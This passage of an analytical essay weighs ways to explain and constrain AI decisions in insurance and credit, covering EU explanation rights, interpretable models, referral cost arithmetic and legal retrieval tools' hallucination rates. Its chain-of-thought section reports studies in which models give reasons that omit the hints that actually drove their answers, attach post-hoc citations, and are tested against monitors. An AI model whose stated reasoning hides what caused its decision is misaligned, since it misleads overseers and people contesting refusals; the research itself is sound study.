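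The judges suggested that a company might comply by telling customers how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For the scan, the insurer could say, "With an exercise plan on file, we would have approved this request." An insurer can check this for any kind of model by rerunning it with that fact changed. However, the answer means little if the decision also changes when the doctor rewords the note.

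This GDPR duty concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in that respect, because it covers decisions an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. It gives seriously affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). It mostly covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes those for credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

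Article 86's start date is now unclear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying and building Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not mention Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that provisions the amendment did not postpone keep their original dates. On that reading, people have had the right since August. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" do not apply yet, so an organisation could argue that no system qualifies until December 2027.

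None of these laws requires a particular architecture. The CFPB accepts various methods of selecting reasons, and the CJEU asks for an intelligible account of the process, which a company could give for many kinds of system. The July amendment to the AI Act includes a list of technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, which covers symbolic and expert systems as well as machine learning and generative AI. But the laws do make some designs easier to defend. A lender with a scoring formula can calculate its principal reasons from the formula, while a lender with a model that writes free text needs evidence that the model's stated reasons are the real ones.

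### Written reasoning, citations and execution records

A system can show a reviewer the model's written reasoning, citations to the sources for its answer, or a program's execution record, which lists the facts the program received and the rules it applied.

| Kind of reasons | Facts and rules | Match with the process | Scope to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | States them in readable prose, not always correctly | Unknown without testing | Correcting a stated fact may not change the decision |
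| Citations | Point to passages that a reader can check | Do not show that the passage influenced the answer | A reader can show that a passage doesn't support the claim |
| Execution record | Lists every entered fact and applied rule | Exact from the entered facts onwards | Correcting an entered fact has a known effect |

Citations make checking quicker, but they can be wrong, as users of legal research tools have found. Even a correct citation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model relied on the documents it cited, and up to 57% of citations failed. They call this post-rationalisation. The model answers from what it learned in training and attaches a document that happens to agree, so a patient could check the citation and find nothing wrong.

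For the scan request, an execution record might read "exercise plan: no; active treatment: not established; criterion: not met". The rule engine reaches its result only through the recorded steps, so anyone with the rules can work out how changing the first entry to "yes" would change the outcome. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, use programs in the logic language Prolog to give taxpayers and auditors a similar trace. A language model may still have filled in the form wrongly, but the patient can correct the entry if the insurer discloses it.

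Records can also cover processes that a language model carries out. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an explanation of an institutional decision must record the reasoning as it occurred rather than summarise it afterwards. Seck's design splits a decision into steps, such as retrieving evidence and checking it against rules, and logs the output of each step as it runs. A code calculated from the contents links each log entry to the one before it, so nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace.

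Such a log shows which steps ran and what each one returned. But a language model writes the output of many steps, and the log preserves that text whether or not it reflects what happened inside the model. Seck also asks for more than the credit rules require, since Regulation B lets a lender calculate its principal reasons after the decision, as long as they come from the factors the system scored.

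### Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what caused its answer by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then picked "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. This and similar biases in the prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

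Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but not by enough. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. For an insurer, a similar hint might be a note in the file that a senior reviewer expects a refusal.

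Barez and colleagues (2025) reviewed this evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treated this text as a way to interpret the model. They argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that purpose. A model can make an error in its written steps and still give the right answer, so something other than those steps produced it. One likely reason is that the network processes information along many paths at once, while text presents a single sequence. They don't recommend abandoning written reasoning, but they want developers to verify it with experiments, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

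Newer tests are more favourable, at least for hard problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that took work to use, and the models almost always showed that work in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Written reasoning is part of the computation and hard to fake if the model needs it to reach the answer, but it may be a rationalisation if the model could have answered without it.

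In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for systematic cases in which a model contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions and justifying each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model left out most of the planted hints, so a model can be almost free of one kind of unfaithfulness and still prone to another.

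This distinction is a problem for coverage decisions. A long tax calculation probably requires written steps, so those steps deserve some trust. But a strong model can apply a six-week rule to a one-page note without writing anything down, and the reasons it gives are the kind most likely to have played no part in the decision. All of these models are more than a year old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

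Another approach is to examine the network itself instead of the model's text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

That tracing covered one small sum, and scaling it up to whole decisions has not worked so far. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team is turning instead to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Its tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors the company runs in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough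 to be the main safeguard. A lender therefore can't yet rely on them to establish why a model refused a loan.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining black box models at all. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, people can follow how the inputs lead to the output. She wrote before today's chatbots and was criticizing systems that predict crime, loan defaults and illness.

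Her central argument is that any explanation simpler than the black box must misrepresent it in some cases. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, a person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is among the 10% that don't.

Rudin calls the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and payment records. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending from a long questionnaire. Her group's software produced a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models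 fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

Both methods in the COMPAS comparison are right only about two-thirds of the time, so credit scoring is a better test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain black-box predictions of loan repayment, and Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, report that this model was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried. Rudin proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

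Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disputes the priority she gives to understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works. His argument is persuasive for a diagnosis, where the patient mainly wants the right treatment. It is much less persuasive for a refusal, because evidence that the system is usually right doesn't help someone who believes the insurer made a mistake in their own case to contest it.

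Interpretable models may also help human oversight less than Rudin hopes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better than others did, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An insurer that adopts a readable rule list still can't assume that its nurses will catch the list's errors.

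The greatest difficulty with the decisions considered here is that the evidence is written in prose. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest once someone has turned a case into a table, and for the scan request that conversion is much of the work. A points table cannot determine from an office note whether "exercises at home as instructed" implies that a plan exists. Her argument therefore applies most directly after the note has been read, when "exercise plan: no" is already entered in a form and a written rule can complete the decision.

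## The argument for giving up flexibility, and when it holds

Rudin would replace a model that people can't follow with one that they can. For decisions that begin with prose, several recent designs keep the language model but take some of the decision away from it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A severe error costs more than a case referred to a person.
2. A model that writes freely can behave in ways that nobody can list or test in advance.
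3. An enforced limit removes a whole class of behaviours, while training or prompting only makes them rarer.
4. The flexibility lost is worth less than the risk removed.

If all four premises hold, designers should accept the limit. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it depends on costs and error rates that differ between organisations and change with each new model.

### Four versions of the argument

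Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) work in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like deliveries and hospital capacity. In *Assured Autonomy*, they describe an "autonomy paradox", in which a system needs more structure the more it does without people. They argue that average performance is a weak guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. One of their examples is a Waymo recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025. The company's software could let self-driving cars pass stopped school buses. Cars seldom meet a stopped school bus, so a fault like this would barely affect their average record.

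In *Grounded Inference*, O'Neill (2026) is more concerned with the unreliability of instructions, arguing that a prompt isn't a command because other text in the input can outweigh it. O'Neill therefore recommends that engineers use a generative model only for work that ordinary code can't do, such as interpreting prose, and have fixed code check its output. If the output still fails after a few attempts, the software stops and leaves the case to a person.

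O'Neill reports no experiments, and one step of the example design doesn't fully follow the principle. A model writes a program to read incoming data, and the same model then judges whether the results match the documentation, so the second check is an incremental fix. O'Neill also considers exact reproducibility practically infeasible at scale. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang contradict this, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

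Agrawal (2026), in *REGAL*, is the most explicit about the flexibility lost by limiting a model. REGAL is designed to answer engineers' questions about a company's software, such as why an iPhone app crashed more often yesterday. Letting the model write its own database queries would be more flexible, but REGAL only lets it choose from a finite list of measurements, such as crash rate or recent releases, which engineers have defined in a central registry. Agrawal is concerned that a generated query can run without an error message and still combine the wrong records or expose private ones.

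The design puts "determinism, governance, and reproducibility over maximal query expressiveness", which Agrawal thinks may be preferable in regulated settings. The only evidence is a prototype that Agrawal did not test against a system that writes queries. The limit also applies only to the figures. The model still writes the explanation, so it could report the correct crash rate but attribute it to the wrong release.

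Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, apply the argument to office work such as prior authorization, where a model writes the program for a process once and ordinary software then runs it. But for open-ended tasks, where the steps have to be discovered along the way, they recommend an agent that is free to choose its own steps.

### Objections to each premise

Referring a case also has drawbacks. Patients wait in the queue, and reviewers make mistakes, probably more when the queue is long. Dai and colleagues treat the threshold for referral as a compromise between missed errors, false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload. For a scan request, premise 1 is easy to accept if a nurse can look at the file the same day, because a wrong refusal may delay a diagnosis by months. If the nurses are six weeks behind, a referral does much the same harm as a wrong refusal.

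Premise 2 seems to apply to people too. Nobody can list everything a human reviewer might write, but an insurer can still supervise reviewers by checking a sample of their decisions. It could do the same with a model, but sampling works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If an error occurs independently in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% after about $3/p$ tests, so the insurer needs about that many tests without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$. This means about 300 tests for a rate of 1 in 100, and about 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If Pan and colleagues are right that test results apply only to the configuration tested, the insurer has to repeat the tests after every update.

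Those tests also have to resemble the cases that come later. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, which no training procedure can fully cover in advance, so no one can certify how a model will behave by changing its weights. This supports the premise, but it also counts against rule engines, because the people who write the rules can't foresee every case either. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose a controller that monitors the model as it runs and corrects it, rather than more training or a fixed limit. Engineers control aircraft and power grids in much the same way, without a complete model of them.

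A fixed limit at least reduces what needs testing. An engineer can confirm that a template letter can't cite an invented criterion by reading the code instead of running 30,000 requests. Nowaczyk similarly defines reliability as bounded failure modes rather than the absence of failure.

One of two good objections to premise 3 is that making invented criteria rarer may be enough. If training reduced them to one letter in ten million, an insurer would gain almost nothing from eliminating the rest. This objection holds when the rate is known and stable, but it is much weaker when someone can raise the rate on purpose, such as a clinic that discovers which phrases in a note get scans approved.

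The other objection is that a limit moves errors instead of removing them. A rule engine still depends on correct rules and correct facts, and Dai and colleagues concede that determinism can spread the effects of a wrong rule faster. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) replies that when a model writes code that people then validate, any remaining error is a programming error, which people can find and fix. That reply doesn't cover a model that still reads files. If the model enters 9 weeks of treatment where the note records 4, no line of code is at fault, and a check for plausible numbers won't catch the mistake. Sun's more modest claim seems right. Separating the model's estimates from the rule that acts on them doesn't remove uncertainty, but it does let people tell whether a failure came from the estimate, the rule or its execution.

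The objection to premise 4 is that unusual people lose the most. The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, makes this more precise. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains that an agent can keep outcomes steady in a varied environment only if its own actions vary at least as much. A system with four possible answers can't suit a caseload that calls for forty. The usual reply is that the system passes unusual cases to people, who supply the missing variety. In Langlois's example, drivers who follow a rule of keeping right can still swerve left around an obstruction. The reply works only if the system recognises an unusual case. When it doesn't, the patient gets a routine refusal and the insurer doesn't notice the error.

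### The cost of errors and referrals

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 scan requests. A flexible system decides all of them and gets 4% wrong, which makes 400 errors. A constrained system decides 8,000, gets 1% of those wrong and refers the other 2,000 to nurses, so it makes 80 errors. Let an error cost $E$ and a referral cost $R$, and assume for now that the nurses are always right. The constrained system is cheaper when

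$$80E + 2{,}000R < 400E,$$

which means that $E$ must be more than 6.25 times $R$. If a referral takes $40 of a nurse's time, the constraint pays for itself when the average error costs more than $250.

More generally, if the flexible system has an error rate of $f$ and the constrained one has a coverage of $c$ and an error rate of $k$, the constrained system is cheaper when

$$\frac{E}{R} > \frac{1-c}{f-ck},$$

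provided that $f$ is greater than $ck$. Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

| Change to the example | Constrained system is cheaper if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 referrals |
| Nurses get 5% of referred cases wrong | 9.1 referrals |
| Flexible system gets 1% wrong instead of 4% | 100 referrals |
| Flexible system gets 0.8% wrong instead of 4% | No cost is high enough |

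In the last row, the flexible system makes the same 80 errors as the constrained one and refers nobody. So an insurer that chose a constrained system when the best models got 4% of its cases wrong may have no reason to keep it three years later, unless the constrained system has improved too. Costs are usually harder to measure than error rates, though Jurayj and colleagues estimate them for tax using the real penalties for mistakes.

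Part of the constrained system's advantage comes from giving nurses more work, not from its constraint. If the flexible system referred 2,000 requests at random, it would make 320 errors on the rest instead of 400. That reduction of 80 errors is a quarter of the original difference of 320.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary error is as bad as 5 referrals and a severe one, such as refusing a scan that would have found a tumour, is as bad as 500. If 10 of the improved flexible system's 100 errors are severe, its errors are equivalent to 90 × 5 + 10 × 500, or 5,450 referrals. If 2 of the constrained system's 80 errors are severe, they are equivalent to 78 × 5 + 2 × 500, or 1,390 referrals. Adding its 2,000 actual referrals gives 3,390, so the constrained system is clearly better, even though it makes only 20 fewer errors. The flexible system's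 average error is equivalent to only 54.5 referrals here, well below the 100 in the table.

But the constrained system is cheaper only if it makes six or fewer severe errors. With eight, its total cost is 6,360, which is more than the flexible system's. An insurer therefore needs to know which errors a constraint prevents. A fixed list of answers stops the model from inventing criteria, but that helps little if most of the severe errors come from misreading the file.

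### Chow's rule for abstention

An insurer could let the model decide every kind of case, instead of limiting it, but have it refer the cases it is unsure about. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimal way to choose which cases to refer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* sets out a version in which a system should abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

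If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, deciding costs $(1-p)E$ on average. It should therefore refer the case when $(1-p)E > R$, or equivalently when

$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

If an error is as bad as 6.25 referrals, the system should decide only when it is at least 84% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 99% if an error is as bad as 100 referrals.

The rule also applies when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a wrong refusal is as bad as 50 referrals and a wrong approval is as bad as 5, and let $q$ be the probability that the patient qualifies. Measured in referrals, the expected loss is $50q$ for refusing, $5(1-q)$ for approving and 1 for referring. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to refuse when $q$ is below 2%, approve when it is above 80% and refer everything in between. A patient who has a 5% chance of qualifying should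 see a nurse, although a system that picked the likelier answer would refuse and be right 19 times in 20.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. If an error is as bad as 100 referrals, and a model puts its chance of being right at 99.5% when the true figure is 90%, it will answer with an expected loss of 10 referrals when abstaining would have meant only 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different answers. Language models' estimates are likely to contain such errors because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, developers optimise next-token probabilities for producing language, not for calibrated decisions. If an agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as poorly as that of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests, referring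 its 2,000 least confident cases would be only slightly better than referring 2,000 at random.

An architectural constraint can avoid the problem by referring all cases of certain types to nurses, such as refusals or requests that rely on home exercise. This wastes some of the nurses' time on easy cases, but it doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

### Heiner's condition for an extra option

Chow's rule applies to one case at a time. *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), by the economist Ronald Heiner, considers when an agent is better off without an option altogether. Heiner argued that people follow simple rules because they can't reliably tell when to depart from them. Economists had often explained regular behaviour by assuming that people work out the best thing to do, but a perfectly informed person who responded to every change in circumstances would be very hard to predict.

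Langlois sets out the condition in five terms. Let $p$ be the probability that an option is the right one in a given case, $r$ the probability that the agent uses it when it is right, and $w$ the probability that the agent uses it when it is wrong. A right use gains $g$ and a wrong use loses $l$. The option is worth having if $p\,r\,g > (1-p)\,w\,l$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{r}{w} > \frac{l}{g} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

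The left side is the agent's reliability in using the option, and the right side is the minimum reliability the option requires. If the option is right in one case in ten and a wrong use loses five times what a right use gains, the reliability ratio must exceed 5 × 9, or 45.

Suppose the extra option is to approve a scan that fails the written criteria because good medical practice supports it anyway. Among 1,000 requests that fail the criteria, 100 deserve the exception. If each right approval gains 1 and each wrong one loses 5, a model that approves 90 of those 100 and 2% of the other 900, which is 18, breaks even. If it wrongly approves 5% instead, the losses rise to 225 and the insurer would do better to remove the option, even though the model still approves nine in ten deserving requests. Without the option, deserving patients don't get the scan unless a person reviews their refusals.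 Heiner accepts that a reliable set of options leaves out some that would help under rare conditions.

The condition can also favour flexibility. A better model that granted 95% of deserving exceptions and 1% of the rest would have a ratio of 95, and removing its option to grant them would do harm. But the rarity of deserving requests matters as much as the model's skill. If only one request in a hundred deserved an exception, the required ratio would be 495, and even the better model should not have the option.

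In a 1991 paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois qualified Heiner's theory in a way that fits referral well. An agent that can't reliably match its action to the situation may switch to a general action that works tolerably in every situation. In Langlois's example, a correct match is worth 3, a mismatch is worth nothing and the general action is always worth 2, so the agent should try to match only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Sending a file to a nurse is such a general action, and Chow's rule gives the same two-thirds threshold when an error is three times as bad as a referral.

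Langlois and Miceli also found that greater uncertainty doesn't always favour simpler rules. In the pattern they consider most plausible, agents follow rules when their surroundings are stable, adapt when conditions vary moderately, and return to rules when conditions vary too much for them to keep up. For an insurer, this suggests that flexibility is most valuable for requests that vary too much for a short rule but that a model can still interpret reliably.

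### The bitter lesson

If reliability keeps rising, more options will pass Heiner's test, and limits that made sense for a weak model will hold back a strong one. The history of AI research gives reasons to expect reliability to rise. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) surveys 70 years of that research and concludes that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried for years to use their understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar path. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and methods based on search or learning overtook those based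 on human knowledge.

Recent experiments on harnesses (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) partly support Sutton. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested added structure, such as separate planning and execution steps, on machine-learning engineering tasks. The added structure had a "poor and often negative return" for strong coding agents, and a better model in a plain loop tended to catch up with a weaker one in a specialised harness.

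In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average score from about 0.49 to 0.76. The researchers warn that a stronger model has fewer errors to correct, and that a harness can then interfere with what the model already does well. However, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that control logic written for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, still improved results with models as strong as GPT-5.6-sol.

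All of this evidence is about performance. Sutton's examples are about winning games and recognising words, where better average results are the goal. Even the program that beat Kasparov chose only among legal moves, because its designers had built in the rules of chess. More computation removed the need for built-in advice about which legal moves were good, but the program still needed the rules. A coverage policy resembles the rules more than the advice. More computation cannot be used to discover that the insurer's six-week requirement is really five weeks, because the requirement is whatever the insurer has committed to.

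Assurance also has a different objective from average performance. Dai and colleagues express it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[C(\theta, x)].$$

Here $\theta$ is the design, $x$ is a case and $C$ is the resulting cost. $P_0$ is the usual mix of cases, and $\mathcal{P}(P_0)$ is a set of plausible departures from it. The designer minimises the average cost for the worst mix in the set rather than for the usual mix.

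Which system is better can depend on which of the two objectives is used. In this hypothetical example, an error counts as much as 20 referrals, and the unfamiliar mix occurs when hospitals change how they write their notes.

| System | Cost of 10,000 usual cases | Cost of 10,000 unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 100 errors: 2,000 | 800 errors: 16,000 |
| Constrained | 80 errors, 2,000 referrals: 3,600 | 100 errors, 5,000 referrals: 7,000 |

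The flexible system costs less than the constrained one for the usual mix but more in the worst case. An insurer that cared only about expected cost would choose the constrained system if it thought the unfamiliar mix was more than about 15% likely. An insurer that had to guarantee a tolerable result would choose it at any plausible likelihood. Both conclusions assume that the constrained system detects that the new notes are unfamiliar and refers them. If it confidently misread them instead, it could easily be the worse of the two.

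Sutton's objection is also weaker than it looks because constrained systems use language models too. A better model reads files more accurately and leaves fewer unresolved. Suppose progress cuts the flexible system's error rate to 1%, and the same progress lets the constrained system decide 9,500 cases with 0.2% wrong. The constrained system then makes 19 errors and refers 500 cases, so it is the better choice whenever an error is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a referral, which is close to the original threshold. Whether constrained systems will keep pace is an empirical question, and the engineering results above suggest that systems with some kinds of structure won't.

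Structure that limits what a model can notice is the most likely to become outdated as models improve. A form with five fields reflects its designers' guess about which facts matter. It may have suited a model that got confused by long files, but a stronger one could spot a history of cancer that the form has no place for. Designers can keep the rule engine and still use that ability by adding a field for any other relevant facts. Whenever the model fills in that field, software can send the file to a nurse, so the model's free text can trigger a review but can't cause a scan to be refused.

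## Retrieval and fine-tuning

Retrieval and fine-tuning leave the decision to a model that writes freely and try to make its mistakes rarer. Retrieval changes the model's input, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. This might be enough for an insurer. In the example of 10,000 scan requests, a flexible system that got only 0.8% wrong made no more errors than the constrained one and left no work for the nurses. The most careful tests of whether real systems can reach such a rate come from law and medicine.

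### How retrieval works and where errors enter

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. If it puts the scan policy's sentence on home exercise in one passage and the requirement for a written plan in the next, a search may return only the first.

The software then searches for passages that match the question. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense search, which Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi (2026), in *Engineering the RAG Stack*, describe as part of the standard design, uses neural networks to turn the question $q$ and each passage $d$ into lists of numbers. It then multiplies the lists together:

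$$\text{score}(q,d) = f_q(q)^\top f_d(d).$$

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9). Real lists are far longer. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so dense search can match "exercises at home" with "home exercise program". It is weaker at finding exact terms, which matter a lot in specialised fields.

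Either method can miss the passage that answers the question and return one that only resembles it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a legal tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", and it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran a medical test that included a question about whether poison ivy is contagious. The system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in its answer.

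Many systems then rank the candidates with a slower model that compares each passage with the question, and keep the best few. An outdated rule can easily pass this step, because a repealed rule is often just as relevant to the question as its replacement. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked their tool how Michigan calculates weekly unemployment benefits. It returned a formula that the state has kept in its code as a historical rule and that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The old and new versions of Evolent's scan guideline, which differ in one word about muscle tone, would probably get nearly identical scores.

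Finally, the software inserts the remaining passages into the prompt, sometimes cutting off what doesn't fit, and the model writes an answer with citations. The model can still misread the right passage. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, one answer credited a court with recognising players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

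A real citation can also fail to support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source must exist, support the statement for the right jurisdiction, date and court, and still have legal force.

An insurer can avoid some of these errors. It knows which scan the doctor requested, so ordinary software could look up the current policy by procedure code and put the whole document in the prompt. The system then wouldn't leave out a relevant passage or use an old version. The model would still have to apply the policy correctly to the patient's file.

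### The 2024 test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, both advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' tools, along with GPT-4 without retrieval.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. They graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't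 support what it said, and as incomplete if it refused or gave no sources for its key claims. A separate grader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did, so retrieval probably helped. But the last row shows that a system that often gives no answer can still be unsafe. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers and often had no answer, yet nearly half of the answers it did complete were hallucinated.

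Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, and one answer could have several causes. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, which often retrieved useful passages but produced wrong conclusions from them. In several answers, Westlaw stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

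Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, a filter meant to protect lawyers removed the citations that could have alerted them to the errors.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. The tools were also already changing during the study.

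### Measurements from 2026

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters in which AI hallucinations came up, 1,264 of them from 2026. Growing use would raise that count even if the tools were improving. But the paper also reports that invented citations did not become consistently rarer over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

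*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 test. It combined two search methods with four models and tested them on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any unsupported claim. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, at 20.1% on data protection and 8.3% on the civil code.

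Much of this comes from the length of the answers. GPT-5's answers on data protection averaged about 18 claims, and 1.5% of the claims lacked support. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, an 18-claim answer would contain at least one unsupported claim about 24% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. A three-claim letter would contain one only about 4% of the time. An insurer that wants fewer unsupported statements could start by asking for shorter letters.

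On 142 further questions from a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims more often than the older GPT-4 with dense search. The rates were 22.5% versus 4.2% of answers on data protection, and 33.8% versus 8.5% on the civil code. Das and colleagues note that GPT-5 contradicted the evidence less often, but this finding needs some caution. For several systems, they report more answers with contradicted claims than with contradicted and unsupported claims combined, so they can't have counted the same thing in both measures.

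False premises were a particular weakness on the expert's questions, where GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims about 31% of the time. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that false-premise questions were the easiest category, but they used different questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that systems have become worse at handling them. The weakness matters for insurers because a doctor may assert in a request that the policy accepts four weeks of treatment when it requires six.

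Afane and colleagues ran a test closer to a benefits decision, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. The correct answers came from a survey that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile. A system that always answered "yes" would have been right half the time. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, and an earlier standard retrieval system about two-thirds.

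The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. It records how a statute is organised, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision, and then uses a model to classify whether each provision answers the question. In 181 cases it found a provision that the official survey did not list. The researchers checked all of them, and 135 were real provisions that the attorneys had missed. Counting those as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

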